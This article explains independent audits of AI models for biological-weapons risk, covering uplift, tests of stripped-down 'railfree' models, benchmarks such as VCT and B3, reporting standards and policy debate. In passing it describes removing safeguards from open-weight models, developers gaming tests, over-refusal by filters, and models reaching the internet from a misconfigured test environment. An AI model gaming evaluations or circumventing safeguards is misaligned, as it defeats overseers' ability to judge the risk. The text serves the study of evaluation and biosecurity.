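# Independent audits of AI foundation models for biological-attack risk

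## Biological misuse of AI models and what an outside audit is

In an independent audit for biological-attack risk, people who do not work for the company that built an AI model examine whether the model could help someone make and release a biological weapon. The idea developed in 2023, when chatbots had become good enough at biology to worry specialists in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous organisms. A company that sells a model has reasons to conclude that it is safe, and holds most of the information others would need to check that conclusion. Outside auditors try to address both problems.

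### Know-how and design

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The best known are the general language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learned mostly from text. Others are biological AI models, which learn from DNA, protein or other biological data and predict or design biological sequences or structures. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes models that predict the properties of molecules, evaluate mutations and generate proteins, genes or longer stretches of genome. Researchers used some of them to speed up vaccine development during the Covid-19 pandemic. The review cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Many are small, single-purpose tools, too narrow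 to count as foundation models.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) explains how the two kinds of model raise different concerns. General language models lower the barrier to misuse by giving existing know-how to people who lack it. Small weapons programmes have tended to stall because their staff lacked the necessary skills. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with nerve gas in 1995, had a trained virologist and still failed with biological weapons. Part of the problem is tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that published methods leave out. A model that tailors instructions and helps with troubleshooting might supply some of it. Sandbrink left open whether instructions in words would be enough for people with little laboratory experience.

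The concern about biological AI models is instead that they could raise the ceiling of harm by helping to design agents worse than anything found in nature. The people best placed to use them already have laboratory and computing skills. In 2023, Sandbrink called these risks ill-defined and mostly still to come. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes how scientists have since used trained AI models to design entirely new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not humans, and scientists made them, so the result is better evidence that such design is possible than that an amateur could do it. But the two risks can combine, because a language model can let people operate a design tool in plain English.

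The difference also affects who could be audited. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a leading language model, so an auditor would have few developers to cover. Design tools come from many academic groups and companies, which mostly publish them for anyone to use. Sandbrink therefore proposed outside audits for foundation models, while for design tools he put more weight on review by the developers themselves and on controlled access to the riskier tools.

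### The stages of an attack, and uplift

An attacker has to plan the attack, obtain material, produce the agent in a usable form and release it. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that getting information out of a model is "one small step" on a long pathway, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout. An attack fails if any stage fails, so a model's help could make a large difference at the stage where attackers usually get stuck, but makes little difference at stages that were never the obstacle.

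Nobody can safely test the whole chain. As Guerra said in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times, "you can't test someone actually building a bioweapon". Evaluators of hacking ability can watch a model operate in a simulated network. In biology, detecting a jump in ability would typically take slow and costly laboratory experiments, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio told the same reporters. Evaluators have only snapshots of separate abilities, from which they have to infer the risk.

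Auditors would most like to know a model's uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with only the internet and other ordinary resources. Suppose a hundred people who have never baked try to make a sourdough loaf. All of them have cookbooks and the web, and fifty also have an AI model. If 30 people succeed without the model and 35 succeed with it, the success rate rises from 60% to 70%, an uplift of ten percentage points. If the model helped, it was more likely by explaining what went wrong from a photograph of a failed loaf than by giving a recipe, however good, since the cookbooks already had one.

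The same trial with professional bakers might show no uplift, and a trial whose comparison group had no cookbooks would show a lot. An uplift figure therefore means little unless the reader knows who the participants were and what other resources they had.

### What a test can ask

In its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sorts tests by what they are meant to find out. Broadly, the tests examine what the model can do, whether its safeguards hold, and whether a person does better with the model than without it.

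Safeguards, such as trained refusals, content filters and limits on who gets access, stop a model from giving dangerous help. Because they can also hide what the model is able to do, evaluators test a version without trained refusals or filters (called "helpful-only", or "railfree" in some reports). They bring out its full ability with careful prompting, software tools and sometimes extra training. The result is an upper bound on what the model can do. The Frontier Model Forum wants even this test tied to a particular kind of attacker, such as someone who misuses the public service or someone who steals the model but cannot afford to train it much further, rather than an imaginary one with unlimited resources.

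To test safeguards, evaluators put the protections back and try to obtain dangerous help anyway. The results go out of date quickly, since evaluators have to repeat the test when the developer retrains the model, changes the protections or gives the model a new tool. Measuring uplift requires a trial with human subjects, like the bread trial, in which one group has the model and a control group has, for example, only web search.

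SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an OpenAI model's trained refusals had weakened, although its biological abilities had not jumped compared with its predecessors. SecureBio tested several versions of the model, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. The versions shared one checkpoint (a saved copy of the model at one point in its development) but had different safeguards. With the content filters switched off, an early version refused about 2% of the requests in one set of hazardous tasks, while earlier models tested in the same condition had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout. An evaluator with access only to those versions would have missed the problem, as would one who tested only the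 model's knowledge of biology.

SecureBio did not run a trial with novices, so it did not measure uplift. A capable model does not necessarily make its user more capable. Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024), writing for SecureBio two years earlier, noted that people may need some expertise to ask a model the right question and to notice when an answer is made up.

Whether safeguards work matters much less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several of these models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of the leading closed models. She described removing the safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". Anyone determined enough can therefore get close to the full abilities of such a model.

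### Developer testing, external assessment and audit

Developers test their own models, and in some respects they are best placed to, because they have full access and can test throughout development. But in *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe how launch dates can put pressure on a company's safety staff to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early.

An external assessment is any test of a model by a body outside the company that built it. For example, a university group might send questions to the public version of a chatbot and mark the answers. From here on, "audit" means an external assessment that tests a model against stated criteria, uses access the public does not have, and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on.

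That sense follows Brundage and colleagues. They define verification as confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's claim that its filters block dangerous biology questions, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. An assessment can involve either or both. An audit is an assessment by a third party that verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards, "based on deep, secure access to non-public information". Their proposal covers much more than biology. Auditors would interview staff, read governance records and examine information security, and biological weapons would fall under intentional misuse, one of four headings. Most of the proposal applies only to models whose parameters stay private.

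By that definition, they write, frontier AI auditing "does not yet exist". Their survey of practice up to December 2025 found that most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary user, and only a select few get earlier or greater access. Contracts are confidential and written case by case. Participation is voluntary, and an assessment usually covers a model at one point in time and is not repeated when the model changes. Their verdict is slightly too sweeping, since they also count a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, by the evaluation organisation METR, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Several of the paper's contributors work for bodies that assess AI models and would gain from demand for audits, though the paper's account of current practice is unflattering to those bodies.

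Most current evaluation of AI models for biological risk is therefore external assessment rather than auditing, some of it with unusually good access. SecureBio had 18 days between receiving the OpenAI model and delivering its final report. It could test a railfree version, and it kept control of its methods. It also reviewed its own work against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent assessments. AEF-1 covers how assessors should work, but an audit needs a criterion for the model itself, one that fixes how much biological help is too much and lets an outsider say whether the model passes.

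### Origins, 2023 to 2024

Earlier writers used "audit" more loosely. In 2023, Sandbrink proposed an "external audit" consisting of tests and questions for a foundation model before release, some of them about the steps of biological weapons development. He thought the details should probably stay secret so that nobody could tailor a model or a query to them. He also wanted such evaluations to be mandatory, arguing that a developer who expects a test will reduce dangerous abilities well before it takes place.

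Governments first obtained a promise from seven leading AI companies, which agreed in July 2023 to test their systems before release. The testing would be "carried out in part by independent experts" and should guard against biosecurity risks, among others, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The fuller text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), called for significant attention to how a system could lower barriers to entry for weapons development. Courthouse News pointed out at the time that it was unclear who the experts were or how they would be selected. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

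President Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by size (at least tens of billions of parameters) and partly by danger. The first danger it listed was substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a March 2024 submission to the US Commerce Department, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security interpreted the definition as potentially covering broad biological AI models as well as language models. But the size threshold excluded Evo, a seven-billion-parameter model that can reportedly design DNA, RNA and proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

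While the order was in force, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, asked the public for advice on the work the order had assigned it. In SecureBio's reply of February 2, 2024, Esvelt and colleagues recommended fixed question sets, open-ended questions marked by a second AI model, and practical tasks, with harmless stand-ins where the real task would be too dangerous to run. They also recommended exercises in which people of varied skill play the attacker, and wanted evaluators to test each model before release both with its safeguards on and with them removed. One possible standard would bar a developer from publishing a model's parameters if the model proved dangerous only with its safeguards removed. They conceded that the models of the day did not seem to increase biological risk significantly, and based their case on how fast the models were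 improving.

### The position in late 2026

SecureBio, which now publishes its scores on a public dashboard, reports that leading models have scored above the human-expert baselines on its biology tests. On a virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the questions it answered, against 21.6% for the experts. Developers have responded by releasing some models under extra biological safeguards. Anthropic redirects most biology and chemistry requests from its leading model, Fable, to an older model that it considers safer in those fields, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all vet users who want the more advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times. The companies also often bring in outside evaluators, including SecureBio. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the same reporters that scientists had reached no consensus on the level of risk that AI poses in biology,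 but that they and policymakers were unprepared for it.

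## The case for and against outside audits

Developers already test their own models, with more access than any outsider has, so an outside audit is worth having only if it adds something to that testing.

### The argument for auditing

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Developers gain from favourable results, because a worrying one can delay or restrict a product.
2. Much of the evidence behind the results is confidential, so the public cannot check it.
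3. Few people inside AI companies have specialist knowledge of biological weapons.
4. Each developer tests in its own way, whereas one outside tester can compare rival models on the same scale.

If all four are true, the public has little reason to rely on a developer's own assessment, even an honest one, and a qualified outsider with enough access can provide a better one.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer deciding whether its own product is too risky to release is also pursuing capability, speed and market share. This can distort results even without bad faith, since people in close-knit teams tend to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through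 Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give two examples of what companies in other industries have done under a similar incentive. Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and Merck obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years before the drug came off the market. Neither example is evidence that an AI developer has falsified a biological test, and the practices the paper reports at AI companies are milder. Some model reports give results only for a model with its safeguards on, which can hide a dangerous ability. In ordinary performance tests, companies have sometimes tried several versions of a model to get a flattering score, or compared their model with a competitor's outdated one.

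Developers acknowledge the shortage of specialists. According to the Frontier Model Forum, biosecurity experts can spot risks that AI researchers may miss, and a developer may lack the data or expertise to test in highly specialised or classified areas. But a company could solve that problem by hiring biologists or paying consultants. The shortage is therefore a reason to bring in outside help, while the reasons for that help to be independent are the conflict of interest and the confidentiality of the evidence.

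### What developers publish

Researchers can partly measure how much the public can check. A developer usually releases a new model with a "model report" (or "system card") that describes its safety tests. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and drew up STREAM, a standard for what such a report should include about its chemical and biological benchmarks. These details include how many questions a test contains, which version of the model took it, how human experts scored, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

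Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the tests, two analysts scored the reporting separately. All three authors then settled the disagreements and sent their judgments to the companies for comment.

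Of 23 criteria, the three reports together covered 16 at least partly, including 8 fully. No report met the other 7. These totals combine the best reporting from all three companies, and the reporting on any single test met fewer criteria. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's reporting met 11 of 23 for its best-reported test, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

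Some of the gaps make the results hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a private 33-question test of biological weapons knowledge but gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (One of the expert scores came from a harder version of the test, which biases that comparison in the model's favor.) None of the three companies gave full details of its elicitation (the prompts and tools used to bring out a model's abilities) or said concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model.

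The sample is small and ageing. All three reports came out before STREAM did, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed available. The analysts had also helped to write the standard they were applying. They thought that reporting was improving, and other companies at the time published less or nothing. STREAM covers only the reporting, so a developer could score highly by thoroughly describing a useless test.

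A company can supply much of the missing evidence without an auditor by publishing expert scores, a redacted sample question and the result that would have changed its conclusion. Elicitation details are harder to publish because they might help an attacker or a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest that the developer give them to an independent third party, who would state publicly whether the work followed good practice. The confidentiality argument for auditing is therefore strongest for evidence that ought to stay secret, while publishing the rest more fully would be cheaper than auditing it.

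### When inside and outside testers disagree

An outside audit adds little beyond reassurance unless its results differ from the developer's. In one of the few documented cases where both ran comparable biological tests, OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of SecureBio's virology test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. Both scored 59%, which suggested no improvement. When SecureBio tested the same two models using its recommended method, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

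The difference lay mostly in the format. OpenAI had the models pick a single correct answer, whereas SecureBio required them to identify every correct answer, which is much harder. Reed and colleagues think 59% may have been close to the ceiling of the easier version, which would leave little room for a better model to score higher. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report appeared, so neither concealed anything. But someone who read only OpenAI's report would have missed a gain of nine percentage points. The case supports the argument for a common scale more than the argument about bad incentives.

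Outside testing has also led to fixes. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release work by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. That evidence concerns AI safety in general, but there is also an example from biology. SecureBio's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals had weakened prompted OpenAI to supply a corrected version.

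Outside experts do not always think a company's fixes are good enough. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. Relman said the chatbot helped him plan an attack and answered questions he had not thought to ask. The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company.

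Several other scientists gave the newspaper transcripts of their conversations with chatbots, though only Relman said the fixes a company made after his tests were inadequate. One of the others was Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI. He said that companies cannot fix problems that no expert has warned them about, and that they should restrict a wider range of biological information to approved users.

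Anthropic, OpenAI and Google replied that the transcripts did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had reviewed Esvelt's conversations with an earlier Gemini model and found the information public and harmless. It added that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that plausible text is very different from what a person would need to act. The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical advice could help skilled biologists refine a plan.

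The two sides agree on what the models wrote but disagree about how much it would help an attacker, a problem that any tester faces, inside or outside the company (discussed in the section on what a test score shows about risk). Relman's dispute with his client is different because his contract keeps the model's identity secret, so nobody else can check whether he was too alarmed or the company too relaxed. The company got outside expertise, but the public got no conclusion it could rely on.

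### The developers' position

AI companies accept outside testing but have mostly wanted to decide when it happens. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum described how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate". The Forum considers that these assessments complement a company's internal safety work and do not replace it.

The Forum describes three jobs for an outsider. The first is to check the developer's own work. If a developer has tested its model on the laboratory steps that experts think hold most attackers back, a reviewer could ask whether the questions represent those steps or only general microbiology. The reviewer could also rerun tests whose results fell close to a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer has promised extra safeguards. Reruns often reveal small but important faults, such as a biased scoring method or a result that changes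 with the wording of a prompt. The second job is to test the model with the outsider's own methods, including attempts to get past its safeguards. A conclusion is more credible when people using different methods reach it. The third is to lend expertise to the company's internal team, for example by designing a specialised test, though the Forum acknowledges that this job is less about evaluating the company's safety claims.

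The Forum is cautious because internal teams know their systems best and few outside organisations can do the work rigorously and securely. Outside organisations' methods also vary in quality, and there are no technical standards for these tests, so different assessors' results are hard to compare. The argument about a common scale therefore holds only if one tester covers several developers or testers agree on a method. If each auditor used its own method, readers would have about as much trouble comparing results as they did with the three model reports.

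The weak point in the Forum's account is the phrase "where appropriate", because the developer chooses when to bring in an assessor and how deep the assessment goes. If an outsider is needed because the developer has a conflict of interest, the developer should not make those choices.

Some developers have since gone further than the Forum did. In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* presented third-party assessments as a way to validate the company's claims and guard against blind spots. In May 2026, OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* recommended ways to design such tests. The larger change came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in his 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he now wants mandatory testing by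 qualified third parties for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons, and a government agency with the power to block or withdraw a model. He compares this to the technical inspections that aircraft must pass before they enter service.

### Cost and delay

Some objections would apply to even the best-run audit. Any audit uses staff, computing power and time, and a more thorough one uses more of each. Brundage and colleagues concede that automation can reduce these demands but never remove them. Outside testing can also cause accidents. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an outside partner had misconfigured a hacking-test environment that should have had no internet connection, and that models had reached the public internet from it.

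The usual reply is to match the depth of the audit to the danger. The Forum suggests that a limited check of the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any capability threshold, with independent testing added as a model gets close. Brundage and colleagues would apply the lowest of their four levels of assurance to leading AI systems generally, and the second-lowest to the most advanced developers. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests the delay from an audit can be modest, although SecureBio was testing one model, not examining a whole company.

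A related objection is that audits could lead to tighter restrictions, and researchers may then lose tools they need to find new drugs. Steph Guerra of RAND accepts that open biological data has saved lives. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the datasets most open to misuse. But companies already impose restrictions without any audit. Sanderford said that Anthropic had set its biology filters aggressively, "accepting some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution". McCaslin and colleagues argue that well-documented tests help people avoid both too much caution and too little. An auditor could in principle find that a company was blocking harmless science for no good reason.

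Cost counts against auditing, but it has to be weighed against the benefit. It is a good argument against auditing every model in depth, but a weak one against auditing the few that come close to a dangerous threshold.

### False assurance

People are likely to trust an auditor's verdict more than a developer's, so an audit that relies on a poor test makes matters worse by giving an unreliable result more authority.

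An outside audit can give false assurance in several ways. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they worry that auditing could turn into a checkbox exercise. Even skilled testers miss things, and the Forum expects that people may discover the most dangerous methods of misuse only after release, when many more of them are trying. A company that knows what the test will be can also prepare for it. Volkswagen's fraud worked by manipulating the testing, so an outside auditor offers no protection if a company can arrange to do well just while it is being tested.

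Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that biological uplift is hard to quantify because the data are uncertain and laboratory work relies on tacit knowledge. Without that measurement, it is hard to set a credible baseline or say how low a model must score to count as safe.

Brundage and colleagues propose remedies for stale and careless audits. An auditor would list the assumptions behind a finding, and the finding would lapse automatically once any key assumption stopped being true. The auditor would also state each audit's level of assurance, so that readers could tell a light review from a deep one. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

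No one can yet say how a test score relates to the chance of an attack, so an auditor has no basis for certifying that a model is safe. But an auditor can verify narrower claims, for example that the company tested the version it released, that the filters were on when it said they were, and that its staff brought out the model's full ability before declaring that ability low. The comparison of model reports suggests that readers often cannot check these claims themselves. The risk of false assurance is therefore mainly an objection to bad audits, especially those that conclude more than their tests support.

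### Other defences

Another objection is that safeguards should focus on synthetic DNA rather than on AI models. An attacker who has got help from a model still has to obtain materials, and IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* calls synthetic DNA "the highest-leverage chokepoint" because almost every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic depends on synthetic DNA or RNA. Companies that sell DNA can screen their orders and customers, which can stop even someone who used an unaudited model or no model at all.

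RAND (2026) offers some support for this view. In August it published a strategy, with Guerra as lead author, on the premise that no single safeguard can stop someone from using AI to help build a biological weapon. The strategy consists of nine measures that reinforce one another:

- Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open-source models and managed access to sensitive systems.
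- One expands the screening of products and customers for the materials a weapon would require.
- Three deter attackers by improving early warning, the ability to trace an attack to its source, and the speed of the response to an outbreak.
- Two detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models in real time and by sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments.

Cutting off materials and information may be enough to stop a lone individual, but a state programme or well-funded group can work around such barriers. RAND relies more on deterring these attackers with the prospect of getting caught. RAND's summary of the nine measures does not include outside testing of models.

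That omission is less damaging than it looks, because several of the nine depend on somebody testing models. Managed access requires a decision about which systems are sensitive enough to need it. Safeguards and monitoring work only if they catch what they should, which an auditor could check. Guerra told Axios that AI had luckily not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology, but nobody could say so with any confidence without having tested the models. Still, an audit helps prevent an attack only if the developer or a government acts on the findings.

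The other defences have gaps too. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that uptake of DNA-order screening is uneven around the world, and that many suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit mandate to screen. This is a reason both to improve screening and not to rely on it alone. In *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the think tank CSIS recommends both government-led testing of biological design tools and a better, standardised screening system.

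The objection has force if audits and DNA screening compete for the same resources. Screening happens at DNA companies and auditing at AI companies, so they need not share a budget, but they do need some of the same scarce biosecurity specialists and the attention of the same politicians. In the United States, budget requests for federal biodefence fell by nearly half in 2025, according to The New York Times. Audits probably did not cause the fall, since hardly anyone was auditing AI models at the time, but a government with so little to spend has to choose what to fund. If it had to choose between audits and screening, the case for screening would be strong, because screening can block an attack directly and covers attackers whatever model they use. That is a reason against making audits the main defence, but not against having them.

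### Unaudited rivals

If auditing is voluntary, only careful companies will pay for it, and an attacker can choose a model that nobody has audited. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that selective participation could put responsible developers at a disadvantage while the public remains exposed to the least careful ones.

Supporters of audits reply that an audit can pay for itself. Governments and large companies may prefer to buy from a developer that has passed one, and insurers may offer better terms because they can see what they are insuring. This is plausible for risks that fall on the customer, such as a data leak or faulty code, but less convincing for biological weapons. A business that buys a chatbot subscription is in no more danger from a biological attack than its neighbours are, so it has little reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to misuse, and the market will probably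 reward this kind of safety too little.

Voluntary auditing puts the companies that undergo it at a disadvantage, and a rule that applied to every leading developer would remove most of that disadvantage. This may be part of why a company that already pays for outside assessments would support compulsory testing. Open-weight models are the exception, because a later audit cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Auditing closed models protects the public only to the extent that those models have dangerous capabilities that freely available models lack.

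New abilities usually appear first in the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues argue that lessons from auditing these models can guide the testing of less capable models that later pose the same risks. An audit of a closed model could therefore give governments and DNA suppliers some warning of abilities that may soon appear in models anyone can download, if the auditor is free to tell them.

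## What the tests contain and how they are scored

A structured test of whether an AI model could help with a biological attack starts from a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they would have to do and what they would find difficult. The designers split the attack into stages, look for the points where few people have the necessary skills, and write tasks for those points. They set the scoring rules in advance. They also need a human baseline, usually experts' scores on the same tasks, because a model's score means little on its own.

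### From a threat model to a set of questions

The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), which covers only bacteria, is a useful case because its designers described each step in three papers in December 2025. In the first, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) criticize older question sets for consisting mostly of many unconnected questions. If a model answers only a quarter of them correctly, but that quarter covers almost all of one stage of an attack, its low average score is falsely reassuring. Conversely, if twenty questions all depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model that acquires it will seem to have improved much more than it has.

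They also criticized older test sets for concentrating on sophisticated attackers, although people with little skill are more likely to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. They added that these sets left out the non-biological parts of an attack, such as choosing a target or avoiding detection.

B3 therefore has five levels. The top level has nine categories of activity, from the decision to use a biological weapon, through acquisition and production, to delivery and secrecy. Each category is divided into elements, and each element into tasks, such as working out how many people a stage would need. Each task has queries, which are the things an attacker might want to know, and each query has prompts, which are the exact words an evaluator types into the model. Since every prompt belongs to a task, an evaluator can add up the results for each stage and see where the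 model helps most.

To find where ability is scarce, the team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts and kept the 1,010 that a person with an ordinary search engine could not easily answer. A prompt qualified if the information might not be online, if answering took more analysis than a simple search allows, if the search would take hours, or if the search produced a wrong answer. No experts took the test, so this selection also serves as the human baseline. B3 therefore compares the model with what someone could find by searching, and its evidence of uplift is indirect.

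Test writers often replace the most dangerous organisms with harmless ones to reduce the information hazard. B3 uses the dangerous organisms themselves. A model may know different things about these than about harmless substitutes, since less has been published on handling them in a laboratory and more on their history as weapons. The designers consider the hazard acceptable because the dataset contains no answers.

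When a test has no answer key, people have to score the answers. In the third paper of the series, Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report a pilot on an open-weight model that they did not name. They took steps to keep refusals low, and the model declined about 8% of the prompts. Fifteen experts, some in microbiology and others in biodefence or covert operations, then rated 942 answers. They scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and hazard, meaning how much harm it could do if it became public. They also rated its novelty and how likely a user would be to accept it. The team discarded outliers, took the median rating for each answer, and counted how many answers reached a cautious threshold of 6 and how many reached a more tolerant one of 8.

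The answers averaged 7.3 for accuracy, 4.8 for completeness and 3.4 for hazard. At the cautious threshold, 88% counted as accurate, 42% as complete and 18% as hazardous, but only 10% met all three criteria. Only 1% met all three at the tolerant threshold. The accuracy figure alone would have made the model look far more dangerous than the combined figure. Ackerman and colleagues judged the risk relatively low and gave the model an overall B+ at the cautious threshold and an A- at the tolerant one.

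The overall grade deserves less trust than the ratings behind it. One of the three measures it averages counts answers that are either hazardous or both accurate and complete. At the cautious threshold the paper puts this at 47.6% overall, but at between 76% and 94% in each of the nine categories, and an average cannot be lower than everything that went into it. Another measure is a combined risk score, for which the paper prints this formula:

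(1 − acceptance penalty) × (1 + novelty boost) × (5 × hazard) × (accuracy × completeness ÷ 2)

With the average ratings, the last two brackets each come to about 17. Multiplying them gives roughly 300, but the paper reports an average score of 33 and sets its cautious threshold at 55. Adding them gives about 35, so the designers probably meant a plus sign. These look like errors in the write-up, but an auditor would have to resolve them before basing a decision on the grade.

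### Knowledge benchmarks

Most tests are quicker to run than B3. A knowledge benchmark has a fixed set of questions and an answer key, so evaluators can give the same test to dozens of models. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the SecureBio test that OpenAI gave to o3 in an easier format. It has 322 questions, some with images. The questions cover methods that someone could misuse but leave out openly hazardous material.

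The expert virologists' score of about 22% understates their knowledge, because an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement. On a question with five statements, a virologist who judges each one correctly 80% of the time would get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The score is still useful for comparing experts with a model scored by the same rule.

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, a 2025 comparison of 27 models on eight benchmarks, found that OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as virologists on the text-only VCT questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the full VCT. The model scored 52.0%, the highest result SecureBio had recorded until then, and beat every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done. SecureBio reports results for the full test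 and the text-only questions separately, so scores from different reports are comparable only if they cover the same questions.

SecureBio has built other tests besides the VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work on pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model writes out its answers in full, and a marker scores them against a rubric, which lists the points an answer must include and the errors it must not contain. This format prevents guessing from a list, but the score depends on how well the rubric is written.

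GPT-5.5 outscored essentially all the human experts on these tests too. But the comparison groups are small, and experts often answer only some of the questions. On World Class Bio, the only expert who outscored GPT-5.5 had answered just two questions. A claim that a model is "in the 100th percentile of experts" therefore means only that it beat the people who took the test, on the questions they received.

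### Refusals and corrected scores

A model can lose marks because it does not know an answer or because it refuses to give one, and a simple percentage score does not distinguish the two. *Same Biology, Different Scores* criticizes standard multiple-choice biology benchmarks for this. The distinction matters a great deal in biosecurity because models are most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions.

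How a test counts refusals can change which model looks more capable. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, model A refuses 35 and gets 39 of the other 65 right, while model B refuses none and gets 52 right. If refusals count as wrong answers, B looks more capable, with 52% to A's 39%. The usual correction is to leave out the questions a model refused, which raises A's score to 60% (39 of 65) and leaves B's at 52%.

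The corrected score is the better guide to ability if A would have done equally well on the questions it refused. But A may have refused the hardest questions, in which case its 60% comes from an easier test than the one B took. To beat B on the full test, A would have needed to get at least 14 of the 35 questions it refused right. At its usual rate it would have got 21. If it could have managed only 7, its score on the full test would have been 46%, and B would be the more capable model. The two published percentages are not enough to tell which is the case.

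One remedy is to compare the models only on the 65 questions that both answered. If B got 42 of those right, it scored 65% against A's 60%, and B again ranks above A. A better remedy is to test a helpful-only version of A, which would answer nearly every question.

These are the April results for GPT-5.5, with the models that had higher corrected scores. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the GPT-5.5 test.

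| Test | GPT-5.5 score | Questions GPT-5.5 refused | Models with a higher corrected score, and what they refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | None | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | None | Claude Opus 4 (over half) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 64.7% | 0.1% | Claude Opus 4 (over 90%), GPT-5.4 (35%) |
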